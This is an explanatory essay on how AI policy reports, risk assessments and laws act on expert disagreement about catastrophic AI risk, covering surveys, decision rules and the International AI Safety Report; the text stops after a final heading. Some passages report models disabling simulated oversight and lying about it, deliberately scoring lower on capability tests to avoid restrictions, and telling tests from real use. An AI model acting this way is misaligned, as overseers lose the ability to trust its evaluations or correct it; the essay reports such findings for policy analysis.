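# How AI policy reports and laws have acted on expert disagreement about catastrophic risk

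## What experts disagree about, and the possible ways to act on it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage. People might use AI to build weapons or attack computer networks, or developers might lose control of an AI system. Most of the policy debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them.

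Specialists have argued for years about the size of the catastrophic risk from AI, and some of their estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Governments have had to decide what to do in the meantime. Between 2023 and late 2026, they commissioned scientific reviews and published risk assessments, the European Union and several American states passed laws on frontier models, and California's governor vetoed one such bill. Each of these bodies used a decision rule, which is a stated or implied principle for turning disputed judgments into a decision.

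### How far apart the estimates are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent picture. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. From a list of 24 AI risks, each expert chose the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

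The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

These averages hide the disagreement that matters most here, which is how likely each risk is to cause catastrophic harm. The experts differed sharply on that probability, though they were fairly close on the typical harm to expect from a given risk. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, than about risks like cybercrime, where they could base estimates on past losses. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. Saeri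 and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may lean towards worry, because some members nominated themselves and everyone rated risks in their own field.

People who quote different probabilities of "AI catastrophe" are sometimes talking about different events. A $100 billion loss is a catastrophe in the Delphi study but a "major harm event" in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert in that survey gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 35% among the general public. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses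 rapidly.

Experts sometimes disagree widely about catastrophic risk even when they define it the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 specialists and forecasters who disagreed about AI, and gave them the same definition of an existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of one by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second. Some individuals give higher estimates. In October 2026, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

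Expert estimates already varied widely in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts with one another from June to October of that year. Even after excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers, their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey, conducted a year later, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered one version of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a gap which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares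 these figures with those of a self-selected audience at Harvard, whose mean was 50.5%.

### Facts, evidence and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points at which well-informed people's arguments about existential risk diverge. They took the arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one. Finally, they identified the root conflicts, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

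Of these roots, 40.1% were about whether one thing causes another, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts, and only 11.1% about values. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with well-behaved systems helping to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep modifying themselves and that an existential failure allows no second attempt.

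The diagnosis is useful because different disputes have different remedies. A conflict of values calls for negotiation, whereas research can narrow a causal dispute and forecasts can change as evidence comes in. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that the share of experts who rated AI as the "technology of the century" the likeliest scenario rose from 38% in the first wave of its panel to 53% in the eighth, in spring 2026. Progress can be slow, though. The adversarial collaboration took months and, as Koçak and colleagues note, brought little convergence.

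The 11% figure for disagreements about values probably understates how much such disagreements matter in politics. Podcast guests mostly argue about what will happen, and nobody asks them how much a country should pay to avoid a 1% chance of disaster.

Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as privileged forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In mid-2024, they instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This result undercuts the idea that existential risk dominates researchers' concerns, but it doesn't quite refute the earlier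 surveys, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about fraud.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a similar complaint about the 2023 survey. He read the questions, thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective, and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

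Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all depends mostly on beliefs about history and technological change, and that computer scientists have no special authority on those subjects. They also think that anyone who calls such a transformation inevitable needs to give strong arguments for it. If they are right, a government that defers to "the AI experts" has already taken a position on who counts as an expert.

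An expert's financial interests can also affect how much weight a warning gets. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Some readers will treat his warning as inside knowledge, while others will follow O'Donovan and colleagues, who advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial stake in the technology they are assessing. Asking language models instead does not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models and found a median estimate of 10%, with far less spread than among human experts, but the models learned from much the same text, so their answers are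 not independent.

Finally, people who agree on the odds can differ on how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts for *AI and the Future of National Security*. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Two people with the same estimate could answer differently because they tolerate different levels of risk. Values also affect how risk is measured. The Delphi study's scale had to place a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the collapse of democracy on the same level, and data could not show that they belong together.

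### Decision rules

The textbook method is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability and put the most effort where the product is largest. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that recommends roughly this. But the method needs a probability, which experts cannot agree on, and there is also disagreement about whether such numbers should guide policy at all. Governments can choose other rules, most of which need less information.

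Under a *precautionary rule*, a government acts against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Under an *evidence-first rule*, it imposes no binding limits until someone has shown harm or danger empirically. The two rules differ in whether the *burden of proof* falls on those who want limits or those who want to build without them. When evidence is thin, the side with the burden usually loses. A government that acts early may regulate a danger that never arrives, while one that waits may act too late. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, calls this the evidence dilemma.

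Under an *information-gathering rule*, the government requires disclosure, testing or reporting now and decides later whether to set limits. This burdens developers less than a limit would, and it may produce the evidence that both camps lack. However, it does not reduce the danger unless somebody acts on the findings.

A government can instead set a *trigger* in advance, a condition that brings duties into force. The condition may be a capability (a model proves able to help design a biological weapon), an incident, or a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which the law applies to a model. Training computation is the easiest of these to check but the least closely related to danger.

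*Delegation* means leaving the disputed judgment to someone else, such as a court, an auditor or the developer. For example, a legislature might require developers to take sensible precautions and let a judge decide, after an accident, what was sensible. The legislators then don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but someone else in effect does, and it matters a lot whether that is a judge or the company.

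Few laws follow only one rule. A law may use a compute threshold to determine which companies it covers, require those companies to publish their safety plans, and let them decide what the plans contain.

### Three experts and a $5 billion rule

A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose an AI accident would cost $1 trillion, and a regulation that costs $5 billion would prevent it for certain. The regulation pays for itself if the probability of the accident exceeds the cost divided by the loss:

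break-even probability = $5 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.5%

The government consults three experts, whose estimates are 0.01%, 0.1% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the highest two is close to the gap between the two camps in the adversarial collaboration. Each expert finds the decision easy because none of the estimates is near 0.5%, but the government finds it hard because the decision depends on how it combines the estimates.

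| Way of combining the estimates | Resulting probability | Expected loss | Adopt the regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (highest estimate) | 20% | $200 billion | Yes |
| Mean | 6.7% | $67 billion | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | $2.7 billion | No |
| Median | 0.1% | $1 billion | No |
| Unanimity (lowest estimate must pass) | 0.01% | $0.1 billion | No |

Switching from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, reverses the decision. The geometric mean is included to show that a choice that looks like a technicality can have this effect. It treats a tenfold difference as equally important anywhere on the scale, which seems reasonable for probabilities this far apart.

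One expert's estimate accounts for almost all of the mean. If the expert at 20% came down to 1.6%, the mean would still be high enough to justify the regulation, whatever the other two thought. The median has the opposite problem, because it would stay the same even if that expert went up to 99%. Neither property is obviously a defect, since we can't tell from the estimates alone whether the outlier has noticed something the others missed or is wrong.

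The burden of proof can also be quantified here. If the government requires unanimity, supporters of the regulation must persuade the most sceptical expert to raise their estimate by a factor of 50, and must also win over the expert in the middle. If the government goes by the worst case, opponents must persuade the most worried expert to lower their estimate by a factor of 40. The adversarial collaboration suggests that either would be very hard. An evidence-first government would not make this calculation, because three opinions do not empirically demonstrate harm.

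The calculation makes two simplifications, which favour opposite sides. First, it assumes the regulation would certainly prevent the accident, which few regulations do. If this one removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 10%, and the mean estimate would no longer justify it. How much risk it would remove is a serious gap in knowledge, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which countermeasures work. Second, the calculation counts only the money lost, but a trillion-dollar loss might be worse than that if it also killed people or brought down banks. A government that counted it as five times worse would break even at 0.1%, exactly the median estimate. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to regulate, because they value the loss differently.

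Gathering information can look very attractive on these numbers. Suppose the government considers the three experts equally credible, and tests could reveal which of them is right before anything goes wrong. It would then pay the $5 billion cost of regulation only if the tests showed that the expert who estimated 20% was right. Otherwise it would not regulate, and would accept an expected loss of $0.1 billion or $1 billion. The average cost over the three possibilities is about $2 billion, compared with $5 billion for regulating straight away, so the tests would be worth up to $3 billion.

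A trigger has a similar appeal. Sceptics can readily accept one because they expect it never to bring the regulation into force. Worried experts can accept it if the warning comes before the accident, which is far from certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not. The same difficulty applies to the tests, which can show what a model does today, while much of the experts' disagreement is about models that nobody has built yet.

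## The International AI Safety Report, 2024–2026

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Independent experts write it for governments. They published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, two short "key updates" in October and November 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. They return to the same disputed questions each time, so the editions show how one group of experts has described disagreement about catastrophic risk while promising not to tell governments what to do about it.

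### How the report is made

The report began at Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a shared scientific assessment, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government (2025) committed to providing the report's secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international host for it. In 2026 its staff still came from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

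The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for writing the report. The writers must state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why" they disagree. They must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair tries to find wording that the whole panel can accept and decides alone if that fails. Panel members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and adds that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

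These rules stop governments from deleting sentences they dislike, but they also leave governments uncommitted to anything the report says. They give Bengio the final say over how the report describes the dispute about catastrophic risk, although he has taken a side by warning publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The choice of contributors offers some protection against bias. Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology", have been senior advisers on every edition. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent of the worried experts, joined them in 2025.

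Bengio (2024) explains in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the team took no input from the private sector for the first version, to avoid conflicts of interest, but wanted some for later editions because companies do much of the relevant research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the January 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026.

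The same 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The European Union and the United Nations also had one nominee each, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gained one in 2025. The American nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. By July 2025, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, had replaced him, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The number of countries was still 30 in the November 2025 update.

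Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 29 countries as backers of the February 2026 edition, and the missing one is the United States. Bengio has said that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It isn't clear whether they objected to the text or were pulling out of international agreements. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report, so it could go ahead, but it no longer has the backing of the country where most of the leading frontier developers are based.

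### New wording for an old disagreement

Loss of control is a good test of how the reports handle expert disagreement. It refers to scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The table compares the interim report with the two full editions, the first of which is *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

| Edition | AI systems at the time | Experts' views of the future | Source of the disagreement |
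|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "No significant loss of control risk" | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood |
| January 2025 | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | Experts interpret the existing evidence differently |
| February 2026 | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not at the level required | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention given the severity | Different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment |

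The International AI Safety Report relies heavily on the phrase "some experts", which records that a view exists without endorsing it or saying how many people hold it. The interim report's reason for not counting them is that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is thin but cannot replace the research. That is sensible given how widely survey estimates vary, but readers can't tell whether "some" means five people or half the field.

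Small edits can therefore matter a lot. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the report's description of the risk as the middle group sees it changed from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood", in a sentence that otherwise barely changed. By February 2026, the summary no longer listed the experts who think loss of control is likely as a separate group. It included them with everyone who thinks the risk deserves attention because the outcome would be so bad, a description that fits someone who puts the probability at 2% as well as someone who puts it at 60%. The fuller discussion does mention that some experts consider human extinction plausible.

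The assessment of existing systems also became less reassuring. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, lost track of long jobs, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers and copy themselves onto them. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, a judgment that security incidents later that year would test.

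The biggest improvement is in the last column, where the 2026 edition divides the dispute into whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. This is more useful to a government than "There is no agreed method", which offers no way forward. Laboratory tests can help answer the first two questions. Deployment depends largely on companies and governments, who are also the report's readers, so an expert's estimate of the danger is partly a prediction of how well they will behave. The interim report had made a similar point, that views on several risks often differ because people have different expectations of what society will do to limit them.

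The key updates exist because a yearly publication is too slow, as Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explains in the foreword to the October update. The January edition's writers, for example, finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. In a late note, Bengio admitted that he was among the many experts who had thought one of these results, on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. The October foreword states as fact that new training techniques have made AI systems harder to oversee, and it attributes nothing to "some experts". The writers could do so because they were describing a change that had already happened.

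### Economists and the word "if"

The writers handle the dispute over jobs in a similar way. In May 2024 Bengio and the other writers reported that many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses partly or completely, and called the idea of a dramatic fall in demand for human labour "relatively fringe" among economists. In the summary of the January 2025 edition, they again wrote that "many economists" expected new jobs to make up for lost ones. In the February 2026 summary, they wrote that "economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". Some expect modest effects, and others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks.

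Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, and others that found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. None of these studies shows the general collapse that the interim report called fringe, so new employment figures do not explain the change. Economists' opinions may have shifted, or Bengio and colleagues may have decided that "fringe" was too dismissive.

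The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. One side's claim depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything, so an economist who doubts that this will ever happen could accept the claim and still expect modest effects. The 2026 report more or less acknowledges this, tracing the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. The first assumption is mainly about technology, on which economists have no special authority. A finance ministry that reads "economists disagree" would therefore learn more from testing what AI systems can do than from commissioning more economic research, as it might otherwise do.

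### Scenarios, forecasts and gaps

The 2026 edition adds four scenarios for AI in 2030, supplied by the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems still need a lot of human help with long tasks. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise their own strategies. Each scenario comes with a historical comparison, from the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960, to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially for two decades. The report calls all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities.

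Scenarios like these help a government check whether a plan would work in several futures, but not decide how much to spend preparing for each. Printing four side by side may also suggest that they are about equally likely.

The forecasts include probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These figures are more informative than "some experts think progress will accelerate" because readers can see how far apart the groups are and that neither considers it the most likely outcome.

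However, the 2026 report's discussion of loss of control contains no such figures, although the same institute has published estimates of the chance that AI kills a large part of humanity. Giving numbers for AI progress but not for catastrophe is defensible, because people can check a forecast about progress within a few years. But a government that wants to compare the cost of a regulation with the expected loss from an accident will not find the probability it needs in the report.

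The International AI Safety Report ends each section on a risk with a list of evidence gaps. For loss of control, the gaps include detailed accounts of how it might happen and the point at which a model would be dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards. Such a list is useful to both camps because it turns their disagreement into questions for research. But a government that wants to do nothing can also use the gaps as an excuse to wait until someone fills them.

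### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 edition introduced the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI can improve suddenly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Bengio and the other writers say that measures adopted early "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible".

A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, but it can't undo a harm that has become impossible to mitigate, so anyone who accepts both descriptions has a reason to act early. Bengio and colleagues use more balanced wording in 2026, warning that early action can entrench ineffective measures or even do harm, and that waiting can leave society "vulnerable". The interim report had leaned towards action, appealing in its conclusion to the precautionary principle and arguing that it is urgent to seek consensus and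 to fund work on the risks. That is close to a recommendation, though for funding and discussion rather than limits on AI.

The dilemma makes no recommendation, but it tilts somewhat towards regulation because it leaves out the benefits of AI. Those benefits are outside the report's scope, so the downside of acting too early appears as a bad policy and not as, say, a medical treatment that reaches patients years late. The 2025 International AI Safety Report does say that good policymaking has to consider benefits as well as risks.

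The report's emphasis on missing evidence also favours rules that produce more of it, for example by making developers test their models and report the results. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, drew this conclusion in remarks quoted by China Daily, saying that policymakers should make it a priority to understand the situation better, whatever their views on policy. People who disagree about the risks can accept information-gathering rules more easily than other kinds. Still, an expert who finds loss of control implausible has little reason to want companies to pay for reports about it, and one who finds it likely will think that reports are nowhere near enough.

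The 2025 edition mentions stronger ways to ease the dilemma. Some of the frameworks that companies and governments were developing trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The writers describe both approaches without choosing between them. The choice matters because only the first approach allows developers to release a model that nobody understands.

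The 2026 edition gives grounds to doubt an assumption behind everything so far, that evidence will arrive if governments wait for it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. If models do this, waiting could falsely reassure governments, and a trigger tied to test results might never go off.

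Several developers faced a small version of the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. In effect they followed a precautionary rule, at the risk of adding safeguards that nobody needed. The example shows that there are options besides "act" and "wait", but it doesn't settle what a government should do, since extra safeguards cost a company far less than a delayed or cancelled release.

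### Critics of the report

The earliest recorded complaint came from a member of the panel, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, who objected in an appendix to the interim report that its tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. Seoighe did acknowledge the report's statement that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. The 2025 edition makes that point more prominently, warning in its key findings that uncertainty about AI can lead to fatalism and stating that people's choices will determine what happens. The contents pages of the two later editions list no appendix of differing views, so outsiders can learn less from those editions about what the nominees disputed.

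A worried reader could make the opposite complaint, that writers who need a diverse panel to accept their text will tone down the worst possibilities. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has helped write every edition of the safety report, notes that climate scientists who have to agree tend to concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and may leave out or play down the extremes. In AI, experts disagree most about the extremes. The safety report is less exposed to this pressure than a consensus document would be, because its chair can overrule the panel and its writers can print a minority view without adopting it.

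That freedom leads to the charge of false balance. If a sentence gives "some" experts on each side the same space, a marginal opinion can look like half of a debate. Sceptics can make this charge about the risk of human extinction, and worried experts can make it about the claim that AI systems will never be capable of causing extinction. The usual remedy is to weigh the evidence as well as report the opinions. Bengio accepted this in a note to the interim report and promised that the next edition would sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research were. The 2026 account of loss of control partly fulfils that promise by separating what models have done in laboratories from what they have done in ordinary use, but it doesn't say which side has the better argument.

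*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition from the field of system safety, argues that the edition concentrates too much on technical ways to reduce risk, even though the edition's writers concede that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. System safety studies how accidents arise from the way people, organisations and machines work together. On this view, a reliable model can still be unsafe if a hospital or an army uses it badly. The 2026 edition partly addresses the objection, with sections on competition between companies, the information they keep to themselves, and how society can absorb harms that safeguards fail to prevent.

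The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) points out that the new edition only touches on discrimination, which the 2025 edition covered in more detail. Seoighe had wanted more on human rights in 2024. Bengio and colleagues answer that the evidence dilemma is worst where there is the least scientific evidence, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, can address the broader questions.

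This is a reasonable division of labour, provided that readers know about it. The writers chose these risks because the risks are uncertain, but a minister who reads nothing else could easily conclude that they are the most important. Expert disagreement also takes up more of the narrower report, because the writers cut chapters on some of the best-documented harms.

### Should scientists seek a consensus?

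When the UK government published the report's guiding principles, it cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, as an inspiration. The report and the IPCC are both officially neutral on policy, but they work quite differently.

IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty, each tied to a range of probabilities, and they may describe alternative interpretations. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The process is slow, and full assessments come out roughly every five years. But a government that has approved a summary finds it hard to dispute in later climate negotiations. The AI safety report comes out yearly and does not need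 government approval. Its passages on loss of control use words such as "likely" and "implausible" without giving probabilities, so readers may understand them differently.

Bommasani therefore distinguishes between synthesising evidence, which the safety report does better than anything else available, and forming a consensus, which nobody was doing for AI policy. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, work towards consensus through a standing working group, debates and surveys. Much of the argument is practical. Laws use terms that only specialists can define, such as a "state of the art" evaluation, and specialists haven't agreed on what that is. They also disagree about whether the amount of computation used in training is a good indicator of how dangerous a model is. A considered joint answer to either question would be useful to a legislature, whatever its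 members think about extinction risk.

One objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Some expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but ordinary technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. For example, researchers largely agree that open-weight models, which anyone can download, should be judged by how much risk they add to what already exists, even though they disagree about how much that is. Another worry is that AI companies sponsor NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, which seems optimistic when the subject is regulating those same companies.

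The case for consensus is strong on questions of measurement but weak on the probability of catastrophe. A panel that published only what all its members accepted would let its most sceptical expert decide how much danger the public hears about. An agreed middle estimate would hide that some well-informed people put the risk far higher, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to insure against a disaster. The IPCC's methods for recording disagreement would help, and the safety report could borrow the standard probability terms without adopting the rest of the IPCC's process.

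The United Nations now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A UN advisory board recommended it in 2024, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, defended it by arguing that policy "cannot be built on guesswork", as Common Dreams reported. Shortly before the panel was formed, Bommasani wrote that its function was unclear and that remarks by President Trump at the United Nations in September 2025 might jeopardize it. The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

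The UN panel reaches many governments that have never had a nominee on Bengio's panel. It may also be more willing to recommend policy. Common Dreams described it as calling for a global framework to govern AI, with shared standards and monitoring. The rules of the International AI Safety Report would not allow its writers to make such recommendations.

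## British and American government risk assessments, 2023–2024

While the first International AI Safety Report was being prepared, governments were also assessing AI. Five documents from 2023 and 2024, four British and one American, show how officials, politicians and researchers reached their advice when they could not calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Research "regardless of likelihood"

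The UK government published the discussion paper *Frontier AI* in October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park. Officials reviewed the existing literature, and eight outside experts commented on their work. The eight included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become. The government stressed that the paper was not official policy and did not represent the reviewers' views. It also acknowledged that the paper concentrated on the evidence for risks, which meant it did not present the best case against them.

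The government reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss a real possibility. It called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed", and said that loss of control would require an AI system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed despite countermeasures. The government thought that existing systems showed early signs of this ability, but not enough to pose a significant risk.

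The paper sets no time limit on any of this, and its conclusion avoids the dispute over likelihood: "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". This is the mildest kind of information-gathering rule, since it doesn't oblige any company to test or disclose anything. It is easy to accept because research costs little compared with a catastrophe. A £100 million programme that removed a tenth of the risk of a £1 trillion loss would pay for itself if the probability of that loss were above 0.1%, and all but the firmest sceptics would grant that it is. But likelihood still matters when deciding whether to spend £100 million or £10 billion.

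The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts for a companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The paper concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, although many experts saw one as highly unlikely. This wording puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who would have to show that such a threat is impossible. But it has few practical consequences, because governments prepare for only some of the many disasters that scientists cannot rule out.

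The office called numerical forecasts "a limited tool" because they can leave out regulation, public attitudes and the effects of combining several AI systems. The experts it consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and some expected it never to arrive. The office also noted that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, while independent experts generally could not inspect the systems.

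The experts agreed more about warning signs than about dates. They broadly agreed that the riskiest characteristics included autonomy, self-improvement, the ability to evade shutdown, and a tendency to behave differently in training and in use. A government could in principle use such a list to trigger action, but there was no agreed way to measure the items. The office mentioned some stronger options, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs, without recommending them. The closest it came to advice was saying that work on present harms would be good preparation for some future ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable ones would be inefficient.

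### Five futures and no odds

The Government Office for Science took a different approach in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government did not publish until April 2025. Its staff began with five major uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted on which five were diverse and interesting enough to develop.

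Each scenario only had to be plausible, meaning that the experts generally felt it could happen by 2030. They did not vote on which scenarios were likely. In one, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company claims to have built AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether the system is safe or is hiding things because it knows they are testing it. In another, "AI Disappoints", progress is so slow that investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing.

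Policymakers were supposed to test their plans against all five futures and see where the plans failed. The office identified three "low regret" areas that would help in general: reducing bias in AI systems, improving people's AI skills, and closer international collaboration. Few people on either side of the argument about catastrophe would object to these. More contested measures, such as slowing development or restricting the open release of powerful models, appear in a separate list of trade-offs.

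Looking for low-regret policies is a limited method because it always excludes a costly precaution against loss of control, which might be invaluable in the "knife edge" scenario but a waste of money if AI disappoints. To decide whether to take that precaution anyway, a minister would need to know how likely each scenario is. These scenarios, like the OECD's in the International AI Safety Report, don't include likelihoods.

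The office assumed no new British policies, so that departments could test their own, and deliberately left out any largely benign future. It explained both choices clearly, but a reader who sees five troubled futures may still conclude that the case for intervention is stronger than the exercise can show.

### Three years or thirty

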